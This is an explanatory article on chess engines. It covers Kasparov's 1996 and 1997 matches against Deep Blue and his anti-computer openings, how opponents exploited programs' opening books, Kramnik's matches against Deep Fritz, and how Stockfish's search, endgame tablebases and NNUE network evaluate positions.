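Kasparov averaged 0.67 points per game, only one standard error above the 0.50 expected in an even match. The result is weak evidence that he was the stronger player, so it cannot show how much any one opening choice helped him.

JBNielsen's forum post *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches* shows how much one game can matter. He had a later engine, Rybka 4, check the moves for 30 seconds each and turned the results into ratings, which he warned readers not to take too seriously. Deep Blue came out ahead over the 1996 match, 2713 to 2661. If every game counted equally in those averages, leaving out game 1 would put Kasparov ahead, about 2760 to 2631.

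The openings were not a controlled comparison either. Kasparov lost game 1 and drew game 3, although they shared their first six moves. He drew game 4 and won game 6, which were identical until Deep Blue's fifth move. Epshteyn asked his students to find a win for White after Black's 26th move in game 4. If Kasparov had found it, 4.Nbd2 would have had a perfect record in the match, and the case that he won by leaving familiar openings would look much stronger.

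Technical faults also affected five of the six games. Apart from the missing book in game 2, Newborn describes a delay at the start of game 1, a restart in game 3 and crashes in games 4 and 6. The crash in game 4 lasted 20 minutes. Before it, Deep Blue was going to take a pawn on f5 with its bishop, but after the restart it took one on c4, which turned out to be better. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich thought that the interruption broke Kasparov's concentration, so the crash may have helped Deep Blue in two ways.

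Separating the effect of the opening book from the effect of the type of position would take many games against the same machine, from both quiet and open positions, with its opening books on in some games and off in others. Deep Blue's 1996 record doesn't allow that comparison, because the full machine never played a tournament game outside this match.

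## Why did leaving the book not work in 1997?

Kasparov came to the May 1997 rematch with a plan for beating computers in general. He meant to avoid early fights, play slowly, wait for positional mistakes and make no tactical errors himself. He described this plan in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, an essay he wrote for *TIME* two weeks after losing, and called it the conventional wisdom about anti-computer play. By his account, it worked perfectly in game 1 but not in any later game.

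### What IBM changed

The new machine had 480 chess chips instead of 216 and searched about 200 million positions a second, two to four times as many as before. But even a fourfold increase in speed adds less than one ply to the search.

The builders expected more from the evaluation function, which now had over 8,000 features, some of them added to correct faults from 1996. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, writes that more programming could have made the whole system another two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead. He lists pawn majorities and trapped pieces among the features the revised chip scored. Both had figured in Deep Blue's losses in games 5 and 6 of the 1996 match, though he doesn't say which of the listed features were new.

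The builders could also correct the machine during the match, and Hsu confirms that they changed the weights of features between games. A weakness that Kasparov found in one game might therefore be gone by the next. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich suspected such a change after game 2, and they write that Kasparov's team could no longer be sure which version of Deep Blue he would face.

Grandmasters had looked for weaknesses in Deep Blue before Kasparov could. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), Joel Benjamin had worked full-time on testing and chess knowledge since August 1996, and several other grandmasters, including Miguel Illescas, also tested the machine. Hsu reports that Deep Blue Junior, a smaller version, beat the project's grandmasters by more than three points to one. Their ratings averaged in the high 2500s, so this result put even the smaller machine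 among the world's top ten players.

### What did Kasparov get from his openings?

The table follows Schaeffer and Plaat's account of the games.

| Game | Kasparov's colour | Opening | What he got from it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Quiet Réti | Small, comfortable advantage | Win |
| 2 | Black | Passive line of the Ruy Lopez | No counterplay | Loss |
| 3 | White | 1.d3 | Dominating position | Draw |
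| 4 | Black | 1...c6 and 2...d6 | Cramped at first, later much better | Draw |
| 5 | White | Same first two moves as game 1 | Level at first, later better | Draw |
| 6 | Black | Caro-Kann with 7...h6 | Could not develop his pieces | Loss |

In game 1 Kasparov chose the Réti, a slow opening in which White brings out a knight first and holds back the centre pawns. Deep Blue's second move surprised him. It then wasted a couple of moves and made one poor positional move before suddenly opening the position. Kasparov had calculated the complications correctly. He gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, exchanged queens and won with two pawns that advanced side by side. None of his other pieces or pawns ever crossed the middle of the board. This was the kind of game he had planned, although later analysis found that Deep Blue could have drawn after the exchange of queens.

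Game 3 was his most open attempt to avoid stored openings. He began with 1.d3, which strong players rarely choose. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the opening moves as 1.d3 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.c4 Nf6 4.a3 d6 5.Nc3. The result is a normal position from the English Opening, which usually begins 1.c4. Engines index their opening books by position, so an engine can still use its book if an unusual first move leads to a position stored there.

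Kasparov still got what he wanted from the opening, and many experts thought Deep Blue's position was nearly critical. He then let Deep Blue take a pawn on a3. The players traded queens within three moves, and he never had serious winning chances again.

In game 4, Kasparov played Black and chose an opening that he had never used in a tournament. Nunn, a grandmaster who annotated the game, saw this as more anti-computer strategy, in which Black would exchange one bishop and put his pawns on light squares to form a barrier. Kasparov later gave up a pawn to get his pieces onto good squares, and Deep Blue played without a plan. Kasparov reached an endgame that looked winning, but he was short of time and missed at least one win.

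Game 5 went much the same way. Deep Blue offered an odd exchange of queens that left Kasparov with the better pawns and the initiative. As his g-pawn advanced towards the far end of the board, Deep Blue did not stop it, but used its rook and knight to force a draw by repeated checks.

Kasparov's openings kept producing good positions for him. In 1996 he had won two games in which Deep Blue drifted without a plan, but in 1997 similar drifting only left it in somewhat uncomfortable positions. Schaeffer and Plaat judged that it made fewer and less serious errors than the year before. Once the position became tactical, its search could often save it.

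### Why game 2 surprised him

Game 2 was the strongest evidence against Kasparov's theory of computer weakness. He chose a closed position, a type that Deep Blue reputedly played badly. The extended book got the machine through the opening, which he had not foreseen, but the machine then outplayed him for another 25 moves without either book.

Kasparov could not explain Deep Blue's move 37.Be4. Deep Blue could have played its queen to b6 and won two or three pawns. Instead it put a bishop on e4, which blocked Kasparov's e-pawn and left him with no active plan. He thought only the best human players could find such a move and suggested that a person might have helped.

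Schaeffer and Plaat give a less dramatic explanation. Deep Blue normally spent three minutes on a move but took about 15 over this one. It first preferred the queen move, but that move's score fell as the search went deeper, because Kasparov would have got real compensation for the pawns. Deep Blue could search deep enough to see all of this. Calculation could therefore produce what a human would call a sense of danger, provided that the danger was close enough and the evaluation function scored the resulting positions accurately. Kasparov did not accept this, and decades later he still complained that IBM had never shown him the line that made taking the pawns bad.

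Kasparov's assumption about computers also misled him in this game. He resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move, but analysts soon found that he could have moved his queen to e3 and aimed for a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. The checks extended slightly beyond the depth of Deep Blue's search. Kasparov told Doggers, in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, that he would have played the queen move against a human, but had assumed that a computer could not miss the draw.

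### Did the anti-computer openings fail?

Kasparov pointed out to Doggers that he lost only the two games in which he played a "normal" opening. Illescas divided the games in the same way, according to The Chess Connoisseur (2009), in *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'*. On that division, the anti-computer openings did better:

| | As White | As Black |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-computer opening | 2 points from 3 games | ½ point from 1 game |
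| Normal opening | No games | 0 points from 2 games |

Kasparov scored 2½ points in the four games without normal openings and none in the two with them. But he had White in three of those four games and Black in both of the others, and White has a slight advantage in chess. Comparing only his games as Black leaves one draw without a normal opening and two losses with one.

It is also doubtful that the opening of game 2 was "normal". Kasparov had picked the line to get Deep Blue out of its book, and Khodarkovsky, a member of his team, describes the opening as part of the anti-computer strategy. It was normal for grandmasters in general but not for Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat report a commentator's observation that in both losses he used defences favoured by his old rival Anatoly Karpov. Kasparov knew those defences mainly from playing against them.

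The plan's main drawback was that an opening can be unfamiliar to both players. When its stored moves ran out, Deep Blue could still search. Kasparov had to rely on experience, and he had less of it in these positions than in his usual ones. In *1997 Rematch*, Seirawan, who commentated on the match, thought that Kasparov had outfoxed the computer with unfamiliar openings but had reached positions that didn't suit him.

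Kasparov came to agree. At the press conference after game 6, he said that in another match he would drop the anti-computer strategy and play his normal game (Weber, 1997, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*). He told Doggers 27 years later that his preparation had been very poor and that he had wanted to play "some kind of crazy opening, not my style", with his pieces held back. He would still have avoided the sharpest lines of the Sicilian Defence, his usual choice against humans, but he thought the Ruy Lopez offered better options.

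Fatigue and loss of confidence also mattered. Kasparov said that game 2 haunted him for the rest of the match and that he needed a rest day before game 6. He may have been making excuses for losing, but Schaeffer and Plaat independently describe him as looking beaten after game 4, when the score was level.

### Was 7...h6 a slip or a bet?

The match stood at 2½ points each before the last game. Kasparov had Black and chose the Caro-Kann, a solid defence that he rarely played. Each side lost a pawn in the centre, and on move 5 Deep Blue moved a knight to g5.

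Two moves later, Kasparov attacked this knight with a pawn (7...h6). Black usually moves a bishop to d6 first and plays h6 a move later, when the knight goes back to e4. Here Deep Blue took the pawn on e6 (8.Nxe6) and let Black capture the knight. White gets only a pawn for the knight, but the black king loses its shelter and can no longer castle. The move was in Deep Blue's opening book, so the computer did not have to judge whether this was worth a knight. Kasparov resigned after White's 19th move, about an hour into the game.

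Kasparov knew about the sacrifice. Keene wrote in The Spectator (1997) that an openings manual he and Kasparov published in 1989 condemned 7...h6, and that Kasparov had played this variation himself as White.

Seirawan thought Kasparov had mixed up the order of his moves, as did Schaeffer and Plaat. Their main evidence was his reaction. Seirawan wrote that Kasparov looked as if lightning had struck him, held his head in his hands and quickly banged down his next move.

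Kasparov says he played the move on purpose. In a 2018 statement quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, he explains that machines did not give up a piece for a pawn unless they calculated a concrete return, so he expected the knight to retreat, assuming the sacrifice was not in the book the grandmasters had prepared. Weber reports that on the day of the game, Kasparov's adviser Khodarkovsky called the opening "a gamble" and said Kasparov was counting on the computer's tendency to avoid being behind in material. Hsu, who was on the opposing team, also thought the move might have been deliberate.

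Kasparov's look of horror fits both explanations, since he would have been just as shocked by the capture if he had been counting on a retreat. Khodarkovsky's remark is better evidence because he made it before anyone had time to make up a story, though he had an obvious interest in protecting his friend's reputation. Kasparov also told Doggers that the idea came from a chess program his team had looked at, in which the knight went back to e4. He no longer recalled the program's name. Malcolm Pein, a chess master, remembered that the team was convinced Deep Blue took its openings from a popular program called ChessGenius, and asked him to buy a copy. He told them he was certain that Deep Blue did not.

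The bet is therefore the more likely explanation, but it was a poor bet. Seirawan thought that if the knight had retreated, Black would have had a fine position, with an easier way to free his game than in the usual line. This was a modest reward for risking the match, and Kasparov says he still doesn't understand why he chose the line.

If Kasparov was betting that Deep Blue's book had a gap at one particular move, he was following a known line in game 6 rather than leaving the book. The book covered that move, so we can't tell from the game what Deep Blue would have played there by searching. Seirawan believed that Kasparov's 11...b5, a little later, was a new move. If so, Deep Blue had to find its own replies from then on. It answered with 12.a4, attacked the pawns in front of the black king and won in seven more moves.

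The sacrifice may not have been decisive. *Blue funk* (Keene, 1997) reports that grandmaster Gennadi Timoshenko, a former assistant of Kasparov's, had reached the same position in October 1996 against the program Fritz and a human partner. Timoshenko moved a knight to d5 instead of playing b5, and the position became equal. He published the game in a computer-chess journal two months before the rematch, concluding that Black could defend. In May 1997, Keene compared 7...h6 to falling for the shortest checkmate in chess. By October he thought provoking the sacrifice could have been a masterstroke if Kasparov had prepared for it.

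Seirawan suggested another defence, meant for a computer opponent. Black could make a quiet move with his a-pawn and invite Deep Blue to win his queen for a rook and a bishop. Black already had an extra knight, so he would come out ahead in material, and his remaining pieces would be free to move. Deep Blue made the same exchange in the actual game, but by then 11...b5 had opened lines towards the black king, and the exchange won the game for Deep Blue.

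Accounts differ on when the sacrifice was added to the book. Illescas said in 2009 that the team had worked on this variation on the morning of the game. Kasparov found that suspicious because he had never played the position before. Hsu and Benjamin said the move had been in the book for weeks, and Illescas deferred to Benjamin's memory when Doggers asked him about it. Even if Illescas was right the first time, the team had an ordinary reason to study the Caro-Kann that morning, because Kasparov had answered 1.e4 with 1...c6, the opening's first move, in game 4.

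### Kasparov had no games to study

Deep Blue's team could study everything Kasparov had published or played in public. After the 1996 match he had also visited IBM's laboratory and discussed his impressions with the builders. He had almost no comparable information about the new machine. Hsu states that the 1997 version only ever played six games, all against Kasparov.

Kasparov told Doggers that he had asked for access to Deep Blue's games and that IBM had agreed. But the contract covered only games from official competitions, and there were none. He blamed himself for not reading the contract closely. Deep Blue Junior had played many exhibition games around the country, but it was a smaller machine.

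That left Kasparov with the 1996 match and commercial programs as guides, and the commercial programs were a poor substitute for Deep Blue. In early 1997, Hsu's team tested a single chess chip against two of the best. A hardware fault had slowed the chip to about the same search speed as the fastest commercial program, yet it won all ten games. A player rated 200 points higher scores about 76 percent and would win ten games in a row only about 6 percent of the time (0.76¹⁰ ≈ 0.06), so the chip's advantage was probably more than 200 points. Since the speeds were roughly equal, much of the difference must have come from something else. Hsu saw serious positional weaknesses in the commercial programs, which his chips exploited repeatedly. Kasparov was looking for this kind of weakness in Deep Blue, and the programs on his team's computers would have led him to overestimate it.

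During the match Kasparov also asked for the printouts showing how Deep Blue had chosen its moves. He had not received a complete set when he wrote his essay, although IBM's team leader, C.J. Tan, had promised to publish the logs. Kasparov then challenged IBM to a third match of ten games. Before it began, he wanted to see the records of ten games between Deep Blue and a neutral opponent, played with his representative in the room. IBM declined and retired the machine.

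## Can an opponent exploit the opening book itself?

An opponent can also stay inside a program's opening book and exploit its faults. If the program always gives the same replies, an opponent who has beaten it once can win again by repeating the same moves, as Shannon foresaw in 1950. If the book contains a bad move, the program plays it without the search that might have exposed the error.

### Replayed wins

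Opponents exploited the opening book of Crafty, a chess program by the computer scientist Robert Hyatt. Crafty played more than 20,000 games a year on internet chess servers, so people had plenty of chances to look for weaknesses. According to Hyatt (1999), a favourite tactic was to find a weak line that Crafty's book followed repeatedly, play it until they found a way to win, and then replay the winning game many times. For years Hyatt removed such lines by hand.

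Hyatt could not check the whole book that way. In *Crafty's opening book* (1996), he put the book's size at 3.7 million positions, which a program had extracted from about 200,000 games. According to Crafty's manual, storing more moves from each game makes the program more likely to follow a game too far, into positions where the original player went wrong.

Some bad moves came from the way programs looked up positions. The Ruy Lopez, a very common opening, normally begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6. Black's last move attacks the white bishop, which then retreats. Suppose White instead plays 1.e4 e5 2.Bb5 a6 3.Nf3, leaving the bishop where a pawn can take it. Some programs replied 3...Nc6 instead of capturing the bishop, because that move led to a position in the book, and White could then save the bishop. Hyatt once added extra links between move orders to Crafty's book. He removed them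 after people on the Internet Chess Club found bad moves caused by the links and began to exploit those moves.

### Books aimed at one opponent

Anyone who has a copy of a rival program can look for such lines at home. A 2018 experiment measured the gain from this kind of preparation against the book that came with Crafty 25.0.1, playing Black. Each new White book copied the target's moves and their probabilities at Black's turns. At White's turns, a search chose the best reply, looking deeper in likelier positions. The strongest of these books took 12 days of processor time to build. In 1,000-game matches against the target, it scored 64 rating points higher than Crafty's own book did as White, which is enough to turn an even score into about 59 percent.

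### Random choice and a quick search

The simplest defence is to vary the moves. Crafty ranks the book moves in a position by how often people have played them, how well they have scored, how the evaluation function rates them and what the program has learned from its own games. It keeps the top few and picks one at random, with higher-ranked moves more likely. Hyatt normally kept five moves, but only three against titled players and two against computers, because a wider choice includes more dubious moves.

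Suppose a replayed win depends on four of Crafty's book moves. If Crafty kept five moves at each turn and was equally likely to play any of them, the chance of repeating all four would be (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. If it kept two, the chance would be (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. The real chances are higher because Crafty favours some moves over others. Random choice therefore gives the least protection against strong opponents, who are best able to prepare. It also leaves the bad line in the book, so a patient opponent on a chess server can keep starting new games until it appears.

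A second defence is to check book moves by search. In tournaments, Crafty ran a short search of the moves outside its book. If one of them seemed to win material, it ignored the book and searched normally, so it would take the bishop in the example above. Walter Ravenek, another programmer in the same discussion, gave each book move a bonus of half a pawn and played a book move if it came out best after a search of a set time. Deep Blue's extended book used similar bonuses.

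Neither check can find a refutation that the search doesn't reach. A strict check can also reject good moves, and might have stopped Deep Blue from playing its knight sacrifice in the last game of the 1997 match.

### How Crafty learned from its losses

Hyatt then had Crafty adjust its own book. Debian's *learn.c*, the part of Crafty 23.4 that does this, works as follows:

1. During the game, Crafty notes each of its book moves and whether the book offered an alternative.
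2. When the game ends, it turns the result into a number L between −300 for a loss and +300 for a win.
3. It counts the book moves at which it had a choice. If there were n of them, the k-th receives L × k/n. Any book move without an alternative gets the same amount as the last choice before it.
4. If a move already has a learned value, Crafty averages the two numbers. Otherwise it stores the new one.

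The update rule is therefore

new value = (old value + L × k/n) / 2

After a loss, the engine applies the full penalty to its last choice in the book and the smallest penalty to its first. This is sensible because an early move such as 1.e4 leads to thousands of lines, and a loss in one is little evidence against the others.

For example, suppose Crafty chooses moves A, B, C and D from its book and loses. None of them has a learned value yet. In the next game it chooses A again, then a different second move, E. The book then offers no further choices, and Crafty wins.

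| Move | Value after the loss | Value after the win |
|---|---|---|
| A | −300 × 1/4 = −75 | (−75 + 150) / 2 = 37.5 |
| B | −300 × 2/4 = −150 | −150 |
| C | −300 × 3/4 = −225 | −225 |
| D | −300 × 4/4 = −300 | −300 |
| E | none | 300 × 2/2 = 300 |

According to the manual, Crafty stops playing a book move whose value is below −100 and prefers a move whose value is above 100 to ordinary book moves. The first limit prevents the opponent from replaying the first game, because Crafty will no longer choose B after A. But if these limits apply to this version of the code, one win with E makes Crafty highly likely to play it again. An opponent who then finds a way to beat E can use it to win twice, because the first loss only lowers E's value to (300 − 300) / 2 = 0, and the second lowers it to −300.

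Another drawback of learning from results is that an engine can lose a game long after a good opening. Hyatt's earlier versions of Crafty therefore also used the scores from the first ten searches after leaving the book. Crafty lowered a line's value if the score was bad and did not recover, and raised it if the score was good and stayed good. In the older code that Debian also keeps, deeper searches count for more, and so do surprising outcomes, such as a bad position against a much weaker opponent. Against an opponent with the same rating, a bad score counts four times as much as an equally large good one. Version 23.4 uses these scores only when a game stops without a result.

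Crafty could also record errors it made after the book ended. When its score for a position suddenly dropped, it saved the position and the new score in a file with room for 65,536 entries, which it loaded before later searches. In the manual's example, Crafty moves a knight to g5 and then to h7, where it gets trapped. Crafty's score falls only on the fourth move, from slightly ahead to two pawns behind. If the opponent tries the same trap again, the search reaches the saved position three or four moves earlier, often in time to avoid the trap.

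The Chessprogramming wiki's *Book Learning* quotes Marty Hirsch, who wrote MChess, warning that making unsuccessful moves less likely narrows a book over time, which may improve results against one opponent but worsen them against others. His program also added new moves when the score stayed satisfactory later in the game. RomiChess stored winning lines whichever side had played them, so a person who beat it could later face their own winning moves.

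### Did access to the book help Kramnik?

Kasparov had no games by the 1997 version of Deep Blue to study. Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from him in 2000, negotiated much better terms for his matches against Deep Fritz, a commercial program from ChessBase.

The Chessprogramming wiki reports that ChessBase had to freeze the program's code several months before the October 2002 match in Bahrain and give Kramnik that exact version. During the match, ChessBase could change only which lines in the opening book the program preferred. Kramnik spent a week in Germany practising against the program, and his second, Miguel Illescas, had been on the Deep Blue team.

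The access seems to have helped Kramnik at first. In game 1 he exchanged queens on move 8 and drew easily. ChessBase's *The Berlin Wall Holds. Short Draw in Game 1* (2002) described this as exposing a clear flaw that the team could not repair during the match. Kramnik won the next two games, also from simplified positions.

The Fritz team could still use the book to hide the flaw. According to ChessBase, after two rest days at the halfway point, they steered the program into openings that kept the queens on the board. Kramnik lost the next two games, and the match ended 4–4. The new openings don't fully explain those losses, though. In his foreword to *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), Kramnik says that he blundered a piece in game 5 and chose to sacrifice material in game 6 while he was leading.

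The terms for the 2006 match in Bonn were more detailed. ChessPro's *Kramnik – Deep Fritz* gives the rules:

- Kramnik had to receive the final version of the program by 1 October, eight weeks before the first game. After that, ChessBase could only fix bugs and had to tell him about each change.
- While Deep Fritz was in its book, Kramnik could see the book moves for the current position on a screen, with their results in grandmaster games and the weight the program gave each one.
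- Between games, the team could change those weights and add up to ten plies to the opening of the latest game, but nothing else in the book.
- After each game, Kramnik's team received a printout of the program's analysis, which Kasparov had asked IBM for in 1997.

The screen was less useful than it sounds. Kramnik's team already had the book, so the display mainly showed him changes made since then. It covered only the current move, so he could not use it to see what Deep Fritz would play two moves later. *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* (Friedel, 2022) describes how Kramnik's seventh move in game 1 took the program out of its book, and the operators turned the screen away. A few moves later the game returned to known theory, and Kramnik could look at the screen again.

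Kramnik lost the match 4–2, but his openings were not the main problem. In game 1 he reached an endgame that Seirawan thought Kramnik should have won. In game 2 he played a rare line he had prepared, hardly paused before move 17 and had a comfortable position, but later overlooked a checkmate in one move. Access to the program and its book could help him reach good positions, but he still had to play the rest of the game against an opponent that calculated much better than he did.

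### Do engines still need a book?

The leading engines can now play openings well without an opening book. Stockfish comes with no book, and AlphaZero learned its openings through self-play. Users who want a book can load one into the graphical interface, which plays the stored moves for the engine. Using a book saves clock time and adds variety.

An engine without a book can still repeat itself, because the same search of the same position will usually find the same move. Small differences in timing or memory sometimes change the choice. An opponent who beat the engine once could try to replay the win, but people no longer beat the leading engines in normal games.

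### Surprise moves against human memory

Grandmasters also have something like opening books. They use engines to prepare long lines and memorise them, which leaves them vulnerable to an opponent who plays something else. The grandmaster Jonathan Speelman warns in a column for ChessBase that an engine's evaluation of a position as good, even if correct, may be little help at the board when the opponent plays a move the player has not analysed, including one that ought to lose.

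Top players now deliberately take each other out of memorized preparation. Bloomberg's Kevin Lincoln (2026), in *AI Perfected Chess. Humans Made It Unpredictable Again*, reports that engine preparation has led to more draws at top tournaments, and that grandmasters are winning with moves that are not quite the best. Such moves force the opponent to think instead of remember. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* explains that an engine's evaluation is based on perfect play by both sides and doesn't account for how hard a reply is for a person to find.

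On Hacker News, one reader of Lincoln's article objected that players also analyse these surprise moves heavily with engines. They look for moves that are inaccurate only if the opponent finds the correct line, which may run 10 or 15 moves deep. If so, the player who plays the surprise move is still relying on preparation, and only the opponent has to improvise. Kasparov had no such advantage in 1997, when his unusual openings were unfamiliar to him too.

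Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, has chosen formats in which preparation matters less for both sides. TechSpot reports that he has turned towards faster games and freestyle chess, also called Chess960. Freestyle chess shuffles the starting position, which makes most memorised lines useless.

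## How did later chess engines come to depend less on familiar positions?

For about ten years after Deep Blue's victory, strong players could still beat leading engines by keeping the position quiet. Vladimir Kramnik did this twice against Deep Fritz in 2002, because his advantage in simplified positions grew too slowly for the program's search to detect. Two later games show the weakness more clearly, because in both the pawns blocked each other and left the engine little to calculate.

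### Kasparov against X3D Fritz, 2003

In November 2003, Kasparov played a four-game match in New York against X3D Fritz, a version of Fritz with a three-dimensional display. He was a point behind going into game 3, in which he had White. He pushed his pawns to c5 and b6, Fritz pushed a pawn to e4, and the centre closed. Kasparov could now attack on the queenside (files a to d), and Fritz's only counterplay was to advance its pawns on the kingside (files e to h).

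After 11 moves, the position was the same as in a 1948 world championship game between Samuel Reshevsky and Paul Keres, which The Washington Times (2003) compared with Kasparov's. Keres, playing Black, pushed his h-pawn at once. About 30 moves after this plan had opened lines, his queen and rook invaded through them, and he won.

Fritz calculated well but never found such a plan. On move 17 it could have retreated its knight from f6 to e8 to clear the way for the f-pawn. Fritz was right to reject this, since the reply it calculated, given by Mueller (2003) in *(1) Kasparov,G (2830)*, is an 11-ply exchange of queens and other pieces that ends with Black losing a rook. But Mueller considers the same retreat correct one move later, with the f-pawn to follow.

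The search missed this plan because its benefits lay too far ahead. Black has to move the knight, push the f-pawn to f5, support it with the g-pawn, push on to f4 and exchange pawns on e3. That takes roughly five black moves, or nine plies with White's replies, and only opens a file, with any win of material coming much later. The pawn moves lower Black's score immediately, because evaluation functions of the time usually penalised a king for losing the pawns in front of it. Mueller wondered whether the programmers had forbidden Fritz to weaken its king's position in this way.

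Fritz shuffled its pieces instead, moving a bishop to d6 and straight back to e7. Mueller thought b8 was the more consistent retreat, but noted that a similar arrangement had badly hurt Deep Blue in 1996, when its bishop got stuck on that square. Kasparov won the a-pawn, walked his king to the far corner and broke through on the queenside. Fritz's operators resigned on move 45. According to ChessBase, the program's evaluation still put it only about a pawn and a half behind.

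A closed position did not guarantee success. In *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (3)* (Friedel, 2021), grandmaster Joël Lautier recalls that Kasparov had also outmanoeuvred Fritz in game 2, but lost with a single blunder. The match ended 2–2.

### Nakamura against Rybka, 2008

Hikaru Nakamura exploited a wrong evaluation in his 2008 game against Rybka, the top engine at the time. Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns had blocked the whole board. He then twice gave up a rook for a lesser piece. By Shannon's values, this put him about four pawns behind, but rooks need open files and the blocked board had none.

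A game is drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. An engine scores a draw as zero, so when it evaluates its own position as well ahead, it will choose almost any pawn move over a draw. Rybka made a pawn move for this reason, but it was a serious mistake and Nakamura broke through. He promoted most of his pawns to bishops and gave checkmate on move 271.

Each player had only three minutes for the whole game, or less than 0.7 seconds a move. The result is therefore weak evidence about slower chess, in which engines were already pulling ahead. Newborn calls the 2005 match between the grandmaster Michael Adams and the engine Hydra perhaps the first major match in which an engine crushed a top grandmaster. By 2010 he had little doubt that the best engines were stronger than the best humans.

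### Deeper and more selective search

A deeper search moves the horizon further away, but Deep Blue's builders estimated that each extra ply multiplies the work by about six. Modern engines reduce this factor by sorting the moves and searching the less promising ones to a smaller depth. If one of those moves turns out better than expected, the engine searches it again more deeply.

Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's own measurements, defines the factor B by

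positions searched = B^depth

To reach a depth of 30 from the starting position, Stockfish 9 searched 208 million positions and Stockfish 17 searched 6.3 million. B fell from 1.89 to 1.68. Small differences in B compound as depth increases, and at depth 49 Stockfish 10 searched about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17.

These depths are not directly comparable, because a more selective engine examines fewer lines at the same nominal depth and can overlook a quiet move whose purpose appears only much later. A better test is to give one copy of an engine more time than another. In 1,000 games between two copies of an older Stockfish, the copy with eight times as much time won 561, lost 5 and drew the rest. That is about 218 Elo points, or 73 for each doubling of time. Both copies had the same evaluation function, so the whole gain came from the extra search.

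Search can also correct the evaluation function during a game, as it does in Stockfish 18. For example, if positions with a certain pawn structure repeatedly turn out worse in the search than their initial scores indicated, the engine can lower its scores for other positions with that structure, even if the structure was rare in training. The developers report that this and other refinements made the engine much better at evaluating fortresses, positions in which the stronger side cannot break through the weaker side's defense.

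### Endgame tables

Once few enough pieces are left, unfamiliar positions are no longer a problem, because endgame tables cover every possible arrangement. According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, the engine can use tables for up to seven pieces, including the kings. These tables take up about 17 terabytes. When a line of the engine's search reaches a position in the tables, it uses the stored result instead of an estimate. If the position on the board is already in the tables, the engine considers only moves that preserve the win or the draw.

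Endgame tablebases now add almost nothing to Stockfish's results. The table below shows the gain from six-piece tablebases in fast games. The figure for version 17.1 comes from *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025), a forum post that quotes the project's results.

| Stockfish version | Evaluation | Gain from the tables (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Hand-written | 15.8 ± 1.5 |
| 12 | Network introduced | 7.2 ± 1.4 |
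| 15 | Network | 2.7 ± 1.4 |
| 17.1 | Network | 1.3 ± 1.5 |

The gain halved after the network was introduced, which suggests that the network had learned to evaluate many of these endgames well enough by itself. Another forum member, Jörg Oster, cautioned that the value of endgame knowledge is hard to measure. The test games began from openings that heavily favoured one side, which may have decided many of them before the tables could affect the result.

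The tables are also used in training, so an engine can benefit from them even when it plays without them. *Dev Builds » 20230209-0650* (2023), from Next Chess Move, a site that tests Stockfish builds, reproduces a developer's note about correcting the scores of training positions with the seven-piece tables.

### How Stockfish's network scores a position

Stockfish adopted its neural network, NNUE, in August 2020. The name stands for "efficiently updatable neural network" (written backwards), and the design came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that the network replaces only the evaluation function. The engine still chooses its moves by alpha-beta search.

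In the original design, each input answers a yes-or-no question about one piece and one king, such as "Is there a white knight on f3 while the white king is on g1?" There are 5 types of piece besides the king, 2 colours, 64 squares for the piece and 64 for the king, which gives

5 × 2 × 64 × 64 = 40,960 inputs

At most 30 of the inputs can be "yes" at once, because a game starts with 30 pieces other than the kings. Each input has 256 weights, and the network adds up the weights of the "yes" inputs to get 256 sums. It does the same from the other player's point of view, using that player's king. Two layers of 32 numbers then turn the 512 sums into a single score. Between layers, the network replaces negative numbers with zero and caps large ones, so the value of a piece can depend on what else is on the board.

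Most moves change only a few inputs. If a knight goes from f3 to e5, the engine can update the sums without starting again:

new sums = old sums − weights for the knight on f3 + weights for the knight on e5

With 30 pieces on the board, recalculating one player's sums takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions, while updating them after a move takes 512 additions and subtractions. A capture requires one more subtraction for each sum. When a king moves, all the inputs from that player's point of view change, so the engine has to recalculate those sums.

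When the developers turned this shortcut off in a 2023 version, the engine searched 46 percent fewer positions a second and lost about 68 Elo points. The shortcut has become more valuable as networks have grown. By September 2023, the first layer had 2,560 sums for each player, up from 256. Stockfish 18 also added inputs for threatened pieces, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns.

### How training brings distant consequences closer

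Training adjusts the weights until the network's scores come close to a target for each position. The target combines an engine's score for the position with the result of the game it came from:

target = λ × p + (1 − λ) × r

Here p is the chance of winning implied by the engine's score, and r is the result of the game (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss). The weight on p is λ, and the weight on r is 1 − λ. In one training run from 2022, λ started at 1 and fell to 0.75. With λ at 0.75, a position where p is 0.6 in a game that was won has a target of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.70.

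This can help with plans like the one Fritz missed. If Black usually does well in the training games after advancing the f-pawn in a closed position, the network learns to give a higher score to positions with the pawn on f5. The search then only has to reach such a position, three plies ahead, rather than find the attack that follows 20 moves later. The pattern also applies to positions that never occurred in training, if they resemble the training positions in the features that matter.

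### Self-play and random noise

The network can learn this only if the training games contain such positions. AlphaZero trained entirely on games it played against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, uses the same approach. Killer Chess Training (2025) describes how Leela plays millions of games against itself on computer time donated by volunteers, with no human knowledge in the learning process.

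A program that always played its favourite move against itself would keep seeing the same few openings. AlphaZero's training games therefore included two sources of randomness. The program often chose among moves in proportion to their visits, instead of always playing the most visited one. It also added noise to the network's move probabilities before each search:

new probability = 0.75 × p + 0.25 × η

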